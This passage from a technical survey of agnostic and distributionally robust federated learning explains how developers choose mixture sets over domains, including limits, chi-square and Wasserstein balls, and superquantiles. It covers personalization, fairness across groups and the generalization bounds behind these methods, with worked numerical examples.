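Suppose that domain 2 supplies 25% of the users at launch and 75% later. A model trained for the launch mixture has a loss of 0.377 at launch and 0.863 after the change. Retraining reduces this to 0.662. The agnostic model has a loss of 0.693 throughout, so it is worse than the launch model by 0.316 before the change and better by 0.170 from the change until the retrained model is released. Its average loss is lower only if that delay lasts almost twice as long as the period before the change. The agnostic model is easier to justify when the developer cannot update the model at all, or when nobody can count its users, as with a model that anyone can download and run privately.

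A developer can also estimate weights from the data. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2026) does this separately for each client. Its method summarizes every client's distribution as a long vector. For a given client, it looks for the weighted average of these vectors closest to that client's own vector, with a penalty to limit the effect of noise. It uses the fact that checking whether two such vectors are close is often easier than estimating either one precisely.

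### Giving the model the domain, or each client its own model

A model that receives the domain as an input can treat each population differently. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a phone keyboard completing "I live in the state of". A single model trained on everyone's data would suggest the same state to every user.

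Mohri and colleagues point out that their framework allows the domain as an input, which is useful when the developer knows the domain at the time of use. In the two-domain example, a model with this input reached losses of 0 and 0.693, the lowest possible on each domain. It is therefore best for every mixture, so the Bayesian and the worst-case developer would both choose it. On an even mixture its average loss is 0.347, compared with 0.562 for the pooled model and 0.693 for the agnostic model without the domain.

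In practice, domains are rarely so easy to supply. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* (2020) notes that most public datasets lack information about the user's context, and lists as an open question whether developers can add it without harming privacy. If the domain is a person's race or sex, using it as an input may also be objectionable or illegal.

Each client could train its own model instead, but few have enough data. Mansour and colleagues estimate that the average keyboard user has hundreds of examples, whereas a keyboard model's *pseudo-dimension*, the standard measure of its flexibility, is in the millions. The usual error guarantee for a local model depends on the ratio of these two numbers, so it is useless here. A global model is trained on plenty of data, but its guarantee contains an extra term, the *discrepancy*, which is the largest difference, over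 all available models, between a model's loss on the client's distribution and its loss on the pooled one.

Mansour and colleagues study three compromises:

- *User clustering* trains several models. In each round, a sample of clients choose the model with the lowest loss on their own data, and each model then trains on the clients that chose it. With one cluster this is the global model, and with a cluster for every client it is the local one. Communication costs grow with the number of clusters.
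- *Data interpolation* trains each client's model on a blend of its own data and the pooled data.
- *Model interpolation* combines the predictions of a local and a global model, and needs no more communication than training the global model alone.

Mohri and colleagues suggest the last of these for the agnostic model too, with a mixing proportion learned for each client. Suppose a client in domain 1 has learned from its own data to give label 1 a probability of 1. Averaging this equally with the agnostic model's ½ gives 0.75, which lowers the client's loss from 0.693 to 0.288. A client in domain 2 whose own model also gives ½ keeps its loss of 0.693. The worst loss is therefore unchanged, and averaging removes more than half of the loss that agnostic training added in domain 1.

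Personalization doesn't help a new user who has no data yet. Mohri and colleagues also mention customers of cloud services who have no training data or won't share theirs. The developer still has to choose one starting model for all of them without knowing who they will be.

### Combining predictors from separate domains

Sometimes the developer has a finished predictor for each domain but no labeled data. This is common in speech recognition, where the original recordings may no longer be available. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) studies how to combine such predictors into one that works on an unknown mixture of the domains. It assumes that each predictor has a loss of at most ε on its own domain, and that the developer knows the input distribution of each domain.

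A fixed weighted average of the predictions can fail badly. Suppose domain A contains only the input *a*, whose correct value is 1, and domain B contains only *b*, whose correct value is 0. Predictor A always outputs 1 and predictor B always outputs 0, so each is perfect on its own domain. Any weighted average outputs the same number $z$ for both inputs. Its error is $1 - z$ on *a* and $z$ on *b*, so its error on an even mixture is ½ regardless of the weights.

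In their solution, the weights depend on the input. The *distribution-weighted* rule gives predictor $k$ a weight proportional to $z_k D_k(x)$, where $D_k(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in domain $k$ and the $z_k$ are mixture weights. By Bayes' rule, this weight is the probability that $x$ came from domain $k$ if the population has the mixture weights $z$. In the example, input *a* can come only from domain A, so the rule uses predictor A and makes no error.

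If all the predictors are judged against the same fixed correct answer for each input, some choice of $z$ keeps the loss on every mixture to at most ε plus an arbitrarily small margin. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to find a $z$ for which the combined predictor has nearly the same loss on every domain. Its loss on the mixture with weights $z$ is at most about ε. Since the domain losses are nearly equal, each is also at most about ε, and so is the loss on any mixture. Setting all the $z_k$ equal is simpler but guarantees only a loss of at most ε times the number of domains.

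This proves that good weights exist but doesn't show how to find them. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) gives an algorithm that searches for weights that equalize the domain losses. The algorithm can stop at a local optimum, but this is easy to test for, and it always found the global optimum in the paper's experiments. The paper also extends the theory to cross-entropy and to domains that label the same input differently. When labeling differs, the guarantee for predictors that output proper probabilities weakens as the target's labeling moves away from that of the individual domains.

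In the two-domain example, the input gives no information about the domain, so the distribution-weighted rule becomes a fixed average. Its worst-case loss is lowest when all the weight is on domain 2's predictor, which is the agnostic solution again. The rule depends on inferring the domain from the input, so it removes the conflict between domains only to the extent that their inputs differ.

Target populations may also fall outside the set of mixtures. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012) extends earlier guarantees by the same three researchers to such targets.

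### Two meanings of a mixture weight

So far, a mixture weight has meant the share of future users who will come from a domain. It can also express a judgment about how much each group should count. In their clustering objective, Mansour and colleagues call the weight of client $k$ its "importance". They set it to the client's share of the data and mention equal weights for all clients as an alternative. We could not determine which choice is correct by counting users.

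The formulas are the same whether the mixture weights are forecasts or judgments, but different objections apply. If the weights are forecasts, the full simplex is usually far too large, because no keyboard company expects all its users to come from one region. It makes sense to use a prior and to retrain when the forecast turns out wrong. If the weights are judgments, a group that makes up 3% of users may deserve a decent model whether or not it ever grows. Better forecasts do not change that, and the full simplex is a natural choice because it prevents any group's losses from being hidden in an average.

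The second meaning has its own difficulties. The worst case ignores how many people are affected, so raising the loss of 99 people by 0.405 to lower one person's by 0.144 counts as an improvement if that person is worst off. The domains also may not be groups of people. If a keyboard's domains are the apps in which people type, no domain is owed fair treatment, and the person who gets poor suggestions in email may be the same one who gets good suggestions in chat. For that person, an average weighted by time spent in each app is at least as sensible as the worst case.

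### Good-intent fairness

Mohri and colleagues apply the second meaning to *protected categories* such as race or gender. Each category is a domain containing the examples of the people in it, and the mixture set contains the populations drawn from a single category. An algorithm has *good-intent fairness* if it seeks to minimize its largest loss on any category, which is the agnostic loss over this set.

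They add that this does not worsen results for other categories unless doing so would help the worst-off one, but the objective does not guarantee that. In the two-domain example with the domain as an input, a model could give label 1 a probability of 0.6 in domain 1. Its loss there would be 0.511, although zero was achievable, and its worst loss would still be 0.693, the lowest possible. A developer who cares about the other categories needs another rule for choosing among models with the same worst loss.

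Good-intent fairness also differs from equality. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Handling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Fusion*, define fairness as low variance in accuracy across clients, and argue that for a given average, a higher worst accuracy tends to mean lower variance. In their example, accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have the same average as 0.65, 0.65 and 0.8, but the second set has a higher minimum and lower variance (0.005 against 0.0067). There are exceptions, such as accuracies of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.88, which have the same average and a higher minimum than the first set but more than twice its variance.

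Mohri and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their method, claiming to reduce bias in the training procedure but not bias in the data. For example, an image recognition model trained mostly on pictures of some races may do badly on others. Agnostic training addresses this by giving more weight to the categories with high losses, and measuring the loss on each category also reveals the problem. As an example of bias in the data, they describe a model that predicts salaries from education, age, location and gender, using records in which employers consistently underpaid women. A model that reproduces those salaries exactly has zero loss on women, so agnostic training would not correct the bias.

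## How the set of mixtures is specified

A developer who trains for unknown weights still has to decide how to divide the data into domains and which weights on those domains the model must be robust to. These decisions determine the mixture set and therefore how much accuracy the model loses on the pooled mixture.

### What counts as a domain

With a single domain, the simplex has only one point and agnostic training is the same as pooled training. With one domain per phone, the worst case would depend on a single phone's few hundred examples, too few to tell whether a high loss is due to chance. Mohri and colleagues therefore advise against treating each client as a domain when there are very many clients and the mixture set is the full simplex. They prefer domains that are fairly homogeneous and have plenty of examples.

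Merging groups of clients gives each domain more examples but also mixes people who differ. The paper suggests defining the domains with a clustering algorithm that groups clients with similar distributions, or with knowledge of the application. For a keyboard, the domains could be users' native languages or the apps in which they type.

The choice of domains also determines which changes the model can be protected against. Domains based on apps protect people who move from chat to email, but not Argentine users as a group, because they type in every app. A developer could define a domain for each pair of app and locale, but 5 apps and 20 locales would make 100 domains, many with little data.

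Each device must also identify which domain its examples belong to. A keyboard can detect which app is open, but it usually takes the locale from the phone's language setting, which can be misleading, as it was for the Indian phones in the Gboard search-suggestion project.

### Data partition and client partition

Ro and colleagues describe two ways to form domains when there are far more clients than domains. In a *data partition*, the domains are types of data, and one client can hold several types. Their example is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where questions and answers are separate domains and the same person can post both. In a *client partition*, the domains are groups of clients, and each client belongs to exactly one group. For a Spanish keyboard, they grouped phones by locale, with separate domains for Argentina and the United States.

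Each domain has far more data than a single client. The Stack Overflow training set contains 136 million sentences from 342,000 people, or about 400 per person. The answers domain has 78.0 million sentences and the questions domain has 57.8 million.

A guarantee over the domains can also cover each client. Suppose there are $q$ clients and $p$ domains, and every client's distribution is a mixture of the domain distributions. Any mixture of clients is then a mixture of domains too, so

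$$\max_{\lambda \in \Delta_q} L_\lambda(h) \;\le\; \max_{\lambda \in \Delta_p} L_\lambda(h)$$

where $\Delta_q$ is the simplex over clients and $\Delta_p$ the simplex over domains. For example, if a model has a loss of 1.5 on chat and 1.0 on email, someone whose typing is 80% chat has a loss of 1.4. Nobody who types only in those two apps can have a loss above 1.5, however many phones there are.

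The inequality depends on the assumption about clients, which is strong. In a data partition, it means everyone's chat messages come from the same distribution, and people differ only in how much chat they write. In a client partition, it means all phones in a locale have identical distributions. The guarantee applies to individual clients only to the extent that domains are homogeneous, because a domain's loss is an average that some of its clients can exceed. For example, if two Argentine phones have equal amounts of data and losses of 1 and 3, the domain's loss is 2, less than the second phone's loss.

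### The full simplex and lists of mixtures

Suppose a keyboard has three domains, chat, email and web search, which supply 40%, 40% and 20% of the training data. The current model has losses of 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0 on them, so its average loss over the pooled mixture is 1.4. The worst-case loss for the same model depends on which other mixtures the set includes.

The *full simplex* requires no knowledge of the shares. The worst population consists entirely of web searches, and the loss is 2.0. This choice suits a developer who must give every domain a guarantee, but one domain with mislabeled or unusually noisy data can determine the whole model.

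A developer with specific scenarios in mind can *list* them. One forecast for the keyboard might be 60% chat, 30% email and 10% web search, and another might be 20% chat, 50% email and 30% web search. Because the loss is linear in the weights, the list also covers every population between the two forecasts. If the model's loss is 1.4 on both forecasts, for example, it is also 1.4 on every population between them.

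In principle, a finite list of mixtures can approximate any mixture set. The proofs in Mohri and colleagues and in *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* replace the set with finitely many mixtures, chosen so that every other mixture in the set is close to one of them. The number needed can grow exponentially with the number of domains, so such a list is useful in proofs but impractical to write out.

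### Limits on each share

Giving a *lower and upper limit* for each share is often easier than forecasting whole populations. From the two forecasts, a developer might conclude that chat will make up 20–60% of the examples, email 30–50% and web search 10–30%.

Finding the worst mixture within the limits is a *linear program*, meaning that both the quantity to maximize and the constraints are linear. The maximum is at a corner of the set, and here it is easy to find by hand:

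1. Give each domain its lower limit. This uses up 20% + 30% + 10% = 60%.
2. Give as much as possible of the remaining 40% to the domain with the highest loss. Web search takes 20 points and reaches its limit of 30%.
3. Continue with the next highest loss. Chat takes the last 20 points and ends at 40%, while email stays at 30%.

The loss on this mixture is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.5, which is higher than on either forecast. Neither forecast combines so little email with so much web search. Separate limits don't account for what the developer knows about how the shares move together.

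Setting a separate weight limit for each of thousands of clients would be impractical. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) instead sets one limit for all of them, using a number θ between 0 and 1. With $n$ clients, none may have a weight above 1/(θn). If there are 1,000 clients and θ is 0.1, the limit is 1%, so the adversary has to spread the weight over at least 100 clients. The worst-case loss is then the average over the 100 clients with the highest losses, a quantity called the *superquantile*. Each client can therefore be its own domain without one client alone determining the worst-case loss. When θ is 1, the superquantile is the ordinary average over clients, and as θ approaches 0 it becomes the loss of the worst client.

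An earlier paper on the same approach, *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2020), sets the limits relative to the training shares. It divides each client's training share by its share in a given population, and defines the population's *conformity* as the smallest of these ratios. If the conformity is at least θ, no client's share in the population exceeds its training share divided by θ. The same measure works for domains. In the earlier example of the expensive phones, the cheaper phones supplied 10% of the data but made up 90% of the phones in use, which gives a conformity of 1/9. A developer would need a θ of about 0.11 or less to include that population.

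θ is hard to choose. *Superquantiles at Work* (2022) sets the conformity level θ to 1/5 in a toy federated example, using knowledge of how the dataset was built. A developer with real users doesn't have that knowledge. Pillutla and colleagues avoid committing to one value by training several models with different θ and letting each user choose the one that works best on their own data.

### Balls around the training shares

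A developer who thinks the training shares are roughly right can include every mixture within some distance of them. The *chi-square divergence* between mixture weights λ and training shares $\bar m$ is

$$\chi^2(\lambda \,\|\, \bar m) = \sum_k \frac{(\lambda_k - \bar m_k)^2}{\bar m_k}$$

The set of mixtures can be a ball around the training shares, which contains every mixture whose divergence from those shares is at most a chosen radius. One common choice is the *chi-squared divergence*, $\sum_k (\lambda_k-\bar m_k)^2/\bar m_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the mixture's weight on domain $k$ and $\bar m_k$ is that domain's share of the training data. It is zero when the mixture matches the training shares. One plus this divergence is the mixture's *skewness*, which measures how much sampling error grows when a mixture puts more weight on domains with little data. Another common choice is the *Kullback–Leibler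 (KL) divergence*, $\sum_k \lambda_k \ln(\lambda_k/\bar m_k)$.

In the keyboard example, both forecasts have a chi-square divergence of 0.175 from the training shares. Within a ball of that radius, the worst loss is the pooled loss plus the square root of the product of the radius and the variance of the domain losses (0.14), which is 1.4 + 0.157 = 1.557. This formula holds as long as the worst mixture it implies has no negative weights. A KL ball that includes both forecasts needs a radius of 0.095 and gives almost the same result. The table lists each set's worst case for the same model, with weights rounded.

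| Mixture set | Worst mixture (chat / email / web) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training shares only | 40 / 40 / 20 | 1.40 |
| The two forecasts | 60 / 30 / 10 or 20 / 50 / 30 | 1.40 |
| Limits taken from the forecasts | 40 / 30 / 30 | 1.50 |
| Chi-square ball including both forecasts | 44 / 22 / 33 | 1.56 |
| KL ball including both forecasts | 41 / 23 / 36 | 1.57 |
| No share more than double its training share | 60 / 0 / 40 | 1.70 |
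| Full simplex | 0 / 0 / 100 | 2.00 |

Mohri and colleagues restrict the mixture set to a chi-square ball around the clients' shares of the training data because they can estimate the loss more accurately on mixtures near those shares. The radius therefore reflects how much the developer trusts the data, not how far the population is likely to move.

The two can conflict. The chi-square formula divides by the training share, so the same growth in share adds much more to the divergence in a small domain than in a large one. In the expensive-phone example, the divergence between the phones in use and the training data is 0.8²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1, or about 7.1. The largest possible value, for a population with only cheaper phones, is 9. A ball wide enough to include the phones in use, the example that motivated the framework, therefore admits any share of cheaper phones up to 90%, which is most of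 the simplex.

### The two-domain example with limits

In the two-domain example, label 1 is certain in domain 1 and has probability ½ in domain 2. Suppose the developer is confident that domain 2's share will be between 0.3 and 0.7. If the two domains have equal shares in training, this range is also the chi-square ball of radius 0.16 around the training mixture.

The hardest mixture again gives domain 2 the largest share allowed, here 0.7. The best model for this mixture gives label 0 a probability of 0.35 and label 1 a probability of 0.65. The table compares this model with the pooled model, which gives label 1 a probability of 0.75, and the agnostic model for the full simplex, which gives it 0.50.

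| Domain 2's share | Pooled | Limits 0.3–0.7 | Full simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.452 | 0.524 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.586 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 | 0.837 | 0.740 | 0.693 |

Compared with the pooled model, training with the limits raises the loss at the training mixture by 0.023, whereas training over the full simplex raises it by 0.131. When domain 2's share is 0.7, the limits lower the loss by 0.025. The model with limits has a lower loss than the pooled model only when domain 2's share is above about 0.60, so it is a poor choice for a developer who thinks such shares are possible but unlikely. If the limits are wrong and every user comes from domain 2, its loss is 0.740, compared with 0.837 for the pooled model and 0.693 for the full-simplex model.

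### Penalties and priors

Instead of drawing a boundary, a developer can let the adversary choose any mixture and charge for moving away from the training shares. Mohri and colleagues propose the objective

$$\min_h \max_{\lambda} \; L_\lambda(h) - \mu\, \chi^2(\lambda \,\|\, \bar m)$$

plus a term that discourages complicated models. The number μ sets the price of moving. At zero there is no penalty and the adversary has the whole mixture set, while a very high price brings back pooled training.

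The paper calls this equivalent to using a ball, and for convex losses each ball has a matching μ. But the match depends on the losses, because μ weighs a divergence against a loss. In the two-domain example, the model for the limits 0.3–0.7 corresponds to a μ of about 0.193. With μ = 0.1 the adversary moves domain 2's share to 0.78, and with μ = 0.5 only to 0.60. The same values would give different shares on another dataset. A ball is easier to interpret, since the developer can check directly whether a given population is inside it. With the penalty, the training algorithm does not have to enforce a boundary.

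The same paper suggests a way to use a prior $p(\lambda)$ over the mixture weights when the loss is cross-entropy:

$$\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \big( L_\lambda(h) + \ln p(\lambda) \big)$$

Adding the logarithm of a prior over mixtures to the loss makes unlikely mixtures count for less. If the prior is *log-concave* (its logarithm is a concave function, as with a bell curve), the adversary's problem remains concave and the usual minimax methods still work. Mohri and colleagues mention multiplying the loss by the prior instead.

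Bayesian averaging uses the prior differently. With a prior that makes every share of domain 2 equally likely, the Bayesian's probability for label 1 was 0.75. In the formula above, that prior adds the same constant to every mixture and has no effect, so the solution is 0.50, as for the full simplex.

An uneven prior can have the opposite effect. Suppose domain 2's share will be 0.3 with probability 0.9 and 0.7 with probability 0.1. The logarithms differ by ln 9, so the second population matters only if its loss is higher by about 2.20. No reasonable model in this example has a gap that large, so the solution ignores the second population and gives label 1 a probability of 0.85, which is even less cautious than the Bayesian's 0.83. The logarithm of the prior is large compared with typical differences in average loss, so a developer who used this formula would probably want to scale it down,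 and would then have to choose the scaling factor.

### Weighting individual examples

So far, all the examples in a domain have gone up or down in weight together. Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning*, argue that weights on clients are too coarse. A single client's data can be diverse, and different clients can hold similar examples that ought to receive similar weights. Their adversary therefore weights each example $x$ according to its features:

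$$\theta(x) = \sum_{m} \alpha_m \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|b_m - x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad 0 \le \alpha_m \le B$$

Each $b_m$ is a reference point in feature space, and σ sets how quickly its effect on an example's weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, an example at distance 1 from a reference point receives 0.61 of that point's coefficient $\alpha_m$, and one at distance 3 receives 0.01. When the adversary raises a coefficient, all examples near that point gain weight, whichever client holds them. Other examples lose weight, because the average weight over the training data must be 1.

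Each reference point acts as a soft, overlapping domain, and the cap $B$ limits how much weight it can add. In experiments, Du and colleagues used 200 reference points from the training data, σ = 1 and $B$ = 5, a cap the adversary rarely reached. A smaller σ makes weights vary more sharply between neighboring examples and gives the adversary more populations to choose from. For a fixed model the problem is still a linear program, which the server solves using sums that clients report without sending their data. Du and colleagues also apply the weights to a fairness constraint, which limits the difference between men and women in how often the model predicts a high income, so that the constraint should also hold on shifted populations.

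The method assumes that all clients share the same relationship between features and labels and differ only in their distribution of features. The two-domain example violates this assumption. It has only one possible input, so every example must get a weight of 1. The adversary therefore cannot reweight the examples, and training returns the pooled model, which has a loss of 0.837 on domain 2.

Du and colleagues describe the 2019 framework as a special case of their own. This is true only if the weights may also depend on which client holds an example, which the formula above does not allow. Their conversion between the two also inverts a fraction, giving an example on client $k$ the weight $\lambda_k n_k/n$ instead of the correct $\lambda_k n/n_k$. Weights based on features suit shifts in who uses the model or what they do with it, but they do not cover groups that would label the same input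 differently.

### Doubt about each client's own distribution

Reweighting, even of single examples, can only change the weight of data that clients have already collected. The earlier safeguard for clients with little data uses a *Wasserstein ball*, a set of distributions near each client's own. This also lets the adversary change the examples themselves.

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other by moving probability, where the cost of each move is the amount of probability times the distance it travels:

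$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \gamma}\big[d(x, y)\big]$$

Here γ is a plan that pairs the probability in $P$ with the probability in $Q$, and $d$ is the distance between two examples. Some versions raise this distance to a power. If a client has ten examples, each has probability 0.1. Moving one of them by 2 units gives an average distance moved of 0.2, and so does moving all ten by 0.2 units. The ball of radius 0.2 around this client's data contains both altered distributions, along with every other distribution that can be reached with an average distance of 0.2 or less.

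Bai, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning*, combine such balls with unknown mixture weights. Each client $k$ has a ball of radius $\varepsilon_k$ around its empirical distribution $\hat D_k$, and the developer chooses a mixture set Λ. The population can be any distribution in

$$\Big\{ \sum_k \lambda_k Q_k \;:\; \lambda \in \Lambda,\; W(Q_k, \hat D_k) \le \varepsilon_k \text{ for every } k \Big\}$$

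The adversary picks a distribution $Q_k$ from each client's ball and then mixes them. If every radius is zero, this is the ordinary agnostic framework. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) uses the same construction with the full simplex and studies how likely the set is to contain the true population.

Each client has its own radius, so clients with little data can have larger balls. In theory, the radius for a fixed level of confidence shrinks with the cube root of the sample size when the data are three-dimensional, so a client with 30 examples needs a ball about 2.15 times as wide as a client with 300 does. In 20 dimensions it shrinks with the twentieth root, and halving the radius takes about a million times as much data. For text or images, a developer would have to choose the radius by experiment, without the theoretical guarantee.

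### The coverage guarantee

The full simplex always contains the true weights, so the combined set can miss the true population only because of the balls. The September 2026 paper gives a lower bound on the probability that the combined set contains the true population, and proves it in two ways.

The more direct route is for every client's ball to contain that client's true distribution. If this happens with probability 0.95 for each of five independent clients, it happens for all five with probability at least 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. With 100 clients, this bound falls to 0.006. Raising each client's confidence to about 99.95% restores 95% overall, and in three dimensions this widens the balls by a factor of at most 1.36.

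The other route applies when the clients resemble one another. Suppose the true distributions of any two clients are within a distance δ, and client k's data lie within $\varepsilon_k - \delta$ of its own true distribution. By the triangle inequality, client k's ball then contains every client's true distribution, and it also contains any mixture of them. Only one client needs to meet this condition. If each of five clients independently has a 50% chance of meeting it, at least one does with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, about 0.97. The bound uses whichever route gives the higher probability. This route requires the differences between clients to be smaller than the radius of a ball, and the mixture weights then matter little. When clients differ more, the direct route is the relevant one.

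If the set contains the true population, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss that users will experience. The paper also shows that when every client's ball contains that client's true distribution, the worst-case loss exceeds the users' loss by at most $L(2r + \delta)$, where $r$ is the largest radius and $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between examples. With $L = 1$, $r = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the gap is at most 0.7. More data would shrink $r$, but the limit could not fall below 0.5. The researchers conclude that when differences between clients dominate, a developer gains more by reducing them or tightening the set of weights than by collecting more examples.

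### One ball around the pooled data

A simpler design puts a single Wasserstein ball around the pooled data. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* argues that the ball's radius is hard to choose, because it must be large enough to include every plausible population but small enough to avoid being needlessly conservative.

Because the center of the ball has fixed weights, the radius has to cover any change in the mixture. Suppose client 1's examples all sit at position 0 on a line and client 2's all sit at position 10, with equal amounts of data. If client 2's share rises to 70%, a fifth of the probability moves from 0 to 10, which puts the new population at a distance of 2 from the center. A ball of radius 2 includes this population, but it also includes one in which every example has shifted by 2 units, to positions where neither client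 has data. The radius must be 5 to include the populations made up of a single client. The combined set contains every mixture of the two clients even when the clients' balls have a radius of zero.

Bai and colleagues compared the designs in a simulation with two clients. For the same probability of containing the true distribution, the single ball always needed a larger radius. It also had a larger volume, so the model had to be trained for more populations that were unlikely to occur. The simulation covers one small system, though the argument about the center applies more widely.

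The combined set can be the more cautious of the two. With the full simplex, it always includes single-client populations. On the line above, a pooled ball of radius 0.5 lets client 2's share rise only to 55%, which may be enough for a developer with stable users. That developer could still keep a separate ball for each client by using Bai and colleagues' version and limiting Λ to shares between 45% and 55%.

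## Generalization bounds

Training directly minimizes the loss only on the training examples, whatever mixture set the developer chooses. A *generalization bound* is an upper limit, proved mathematically, on how much higher the loss on new examples can be. In its usual form, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every model in a given family has an expected loss of at most its empirical loss plus a margin. The developer chooses δ, often 0.05, and the margin shrinks as the sample grows.

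For a single model that someone fixed before seeing the data, the margin is simple. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for a sample of $m$ examples. With δ = 0.05, this is 0.122 for 100 examples and 0.039 for 1,000.

Training selects a model for its low loss on the sample, and some models have a low loss there by luck, so the bound has to hold for every candidate at once. With 1,000 candidates, a developer can allow each one a failure probability of δ/1,000, which keeps the chance of any failure at or below δ. This argument, called a *union bound*, raises the margin for 1,000 examples from 0.039 to 0.070. Most model families contain infinitely many models, so their bounds need a measure of size other than the number of models.

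Ordinary bounds also assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) calls this assumption implausible. The agnostic framework allows new examples to come from any mixture in Λ.

### The 2019 theorem

Suppose the developer has $m_k$ independent examples from each domain $k$ and $m$ examples in total, and the loss on one example is never more than $M$. A model's empirical loss on a mixture, $\hat L_\lambda(h)$, is the average of its losses on the domain samples, weighted by λ. Its *empirical agnostic loss*, $\hat L_\Lambda(h)$, is the largest of these over the mixture set. Mohri and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model $h$ in the family satisfies

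$$L_\Lambda(h) \le \hat L_\Lambda(h) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf m}(G,\Lambda) + M\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{\mathfrak{s}(\Lambda\,\|\,\bar m)}{2m}\,\ln\frac{|\Lambda_\epsilon|}{\delta}}$$

The *weighted Rademacher complexity*, $\mathfrak{R}$, measures how well the family of models can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for every training example, and let σ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. For a single mixture, the complexity is

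$$\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf m}(G,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h} \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{m_k} \sum_{i=1}^{m_k} \sigma_{k,i}\, \ell_{k,i}(h)\Big]$$

where $\ell_{k,i}(h)$ is the model's loss on example $i$ of domain $k$, and $G$ is the family of loss functions that the models produce. The expectation is over both the samples and the coin tosses. If the family has only one model, heads and tails cancel on average and the complexity is zero. At the other extreme, suppose that for any sequence of tosses some model has a loss of $M$ on every "heads" example and zero on every "tails" example. The complexity is then $M/2$, which adds $M$ to the bound. The guarantee is empty, since no loss can exceed $M$ anyway. $\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf m}(G,\Lambda)$ is the largest complexity over the mixtures in the set.

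The *cover* $\Lambda_\epsilon$ is the shortest list of mixtures such that every mixture in Λ is within ε of one on the list. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. With two domains, mixtures that give domain 1 shares of 0.50 and 0.51 are 0.02 apart. For ε = 0.01, each entry covers shares up to 0.005 on either side of its own, so 100 entries cover the whole simplex. A smaller ε reduces the term $M\epsilon$ but lengthens the list. Mohri and colleagues suggest ε = 1/√m as a straightforward choice.

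If a developer has a short list of forecasts, the list itself is a cover with no approximation error (ε = 0). The guarantee still extends to every mixture of those forecasts. For two forecasts, the logarithm in the last term is only ln(2/δ).

The *skewness* of a mixture, introduced earlier as 1 plus its chi-square divergence from the training shares $\bar m_k = m_k/m$, simplifies to

$$\mathfrak{s}(\lambda\,\|\,\bar m) = m \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k}$$

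The skewness of a set is the largest skewness of any mixture in it. The pooled mixture has a skewness of 1, and when it is the only mixture in the set, the theorem reduces to the standard bound for ordinary training.

A version of the theorem for each individual mixture replaces $\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf m}(G,\Lambda)$ and $\mathfrak{s}(\Lambda\,\|\,\bar m)$ with their values for that mixture, so the margin is smaller for populations that resemble the training data.

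### Steps of the proof

1. Fix one mixture λ and consider the largest amount by which any model's expected loss exceeds its empirical loss. Now replace one example from domain $k$ with another. Each example in that domain has a weight of $\lambda_k/m_k$, and its loss can change by at most $M$. No model's empirical loss moves by more than $\lambda_k M/m_k$, so the largest excess doesn't either.
2. Apply McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent examples that no single example can change by much. The margin depends on the sum of the squared limits from step 1, which is $\sum_k m_k(\lambda_k M/m_k)^2 = M^2\sum_k \lambda_k^2/m_k$. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest excess is therefore at most its expected value plus $M\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln(1/\delta)\sum_k \lambda_k^2/m_k}$.
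3. Bound the expected value by twice the Rademacher complexity. The usual argument replaces each expected loss with the average on an imaginary second sample of the same size. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample changes nothing on average, so a coin toss can decide each swap. Each sample then contributes one complexity term. (The printed proof omits the factor of 2, which the theorem includes.)
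4. Use a union bound over the cover. Each mixture on the list gets a failure probability of $\delta/|\Lambda_\epsilon|$, which turns ln(1/δ) into $\ln(|\Lambda_\epsilon|/\delta)$. Every other mixture in the set is within ε of one on the list, so its loss differs by at most $M\epsilon$.
5. Rewrite the sum from step 2. Expanding the squares in the chi-square divergence gives $\sum_k \lambda_k^2/\bar m_k - 2\sum_k\lambda_k + \sum_k \bar m_k$. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so this equals $m\sum_k\lambda_k^2/m_k - 1$. Hence $\sum_k\lambda_k^2/m_k$ is the skewness divided by $m$.

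Strictly speaking, for a mixture that is not on the list, step 4 uses the complexity and skewness of the nearest mixture on the list, so the bound for single mixtures changes slightly. The bound on the agnostic loss does not change as long as the list lies inside Λ, because it uses the largest complexity and skewness over all of Λ.

### Effective sample size

Dividing the total sample size by the skewness gives the *effective sample size*, $1/\sum_k(\lambda_k^2/m_k)$. For one fixed model and one mixture, the margin is the same as if the developer had drawn that many examples directly from the mixture.

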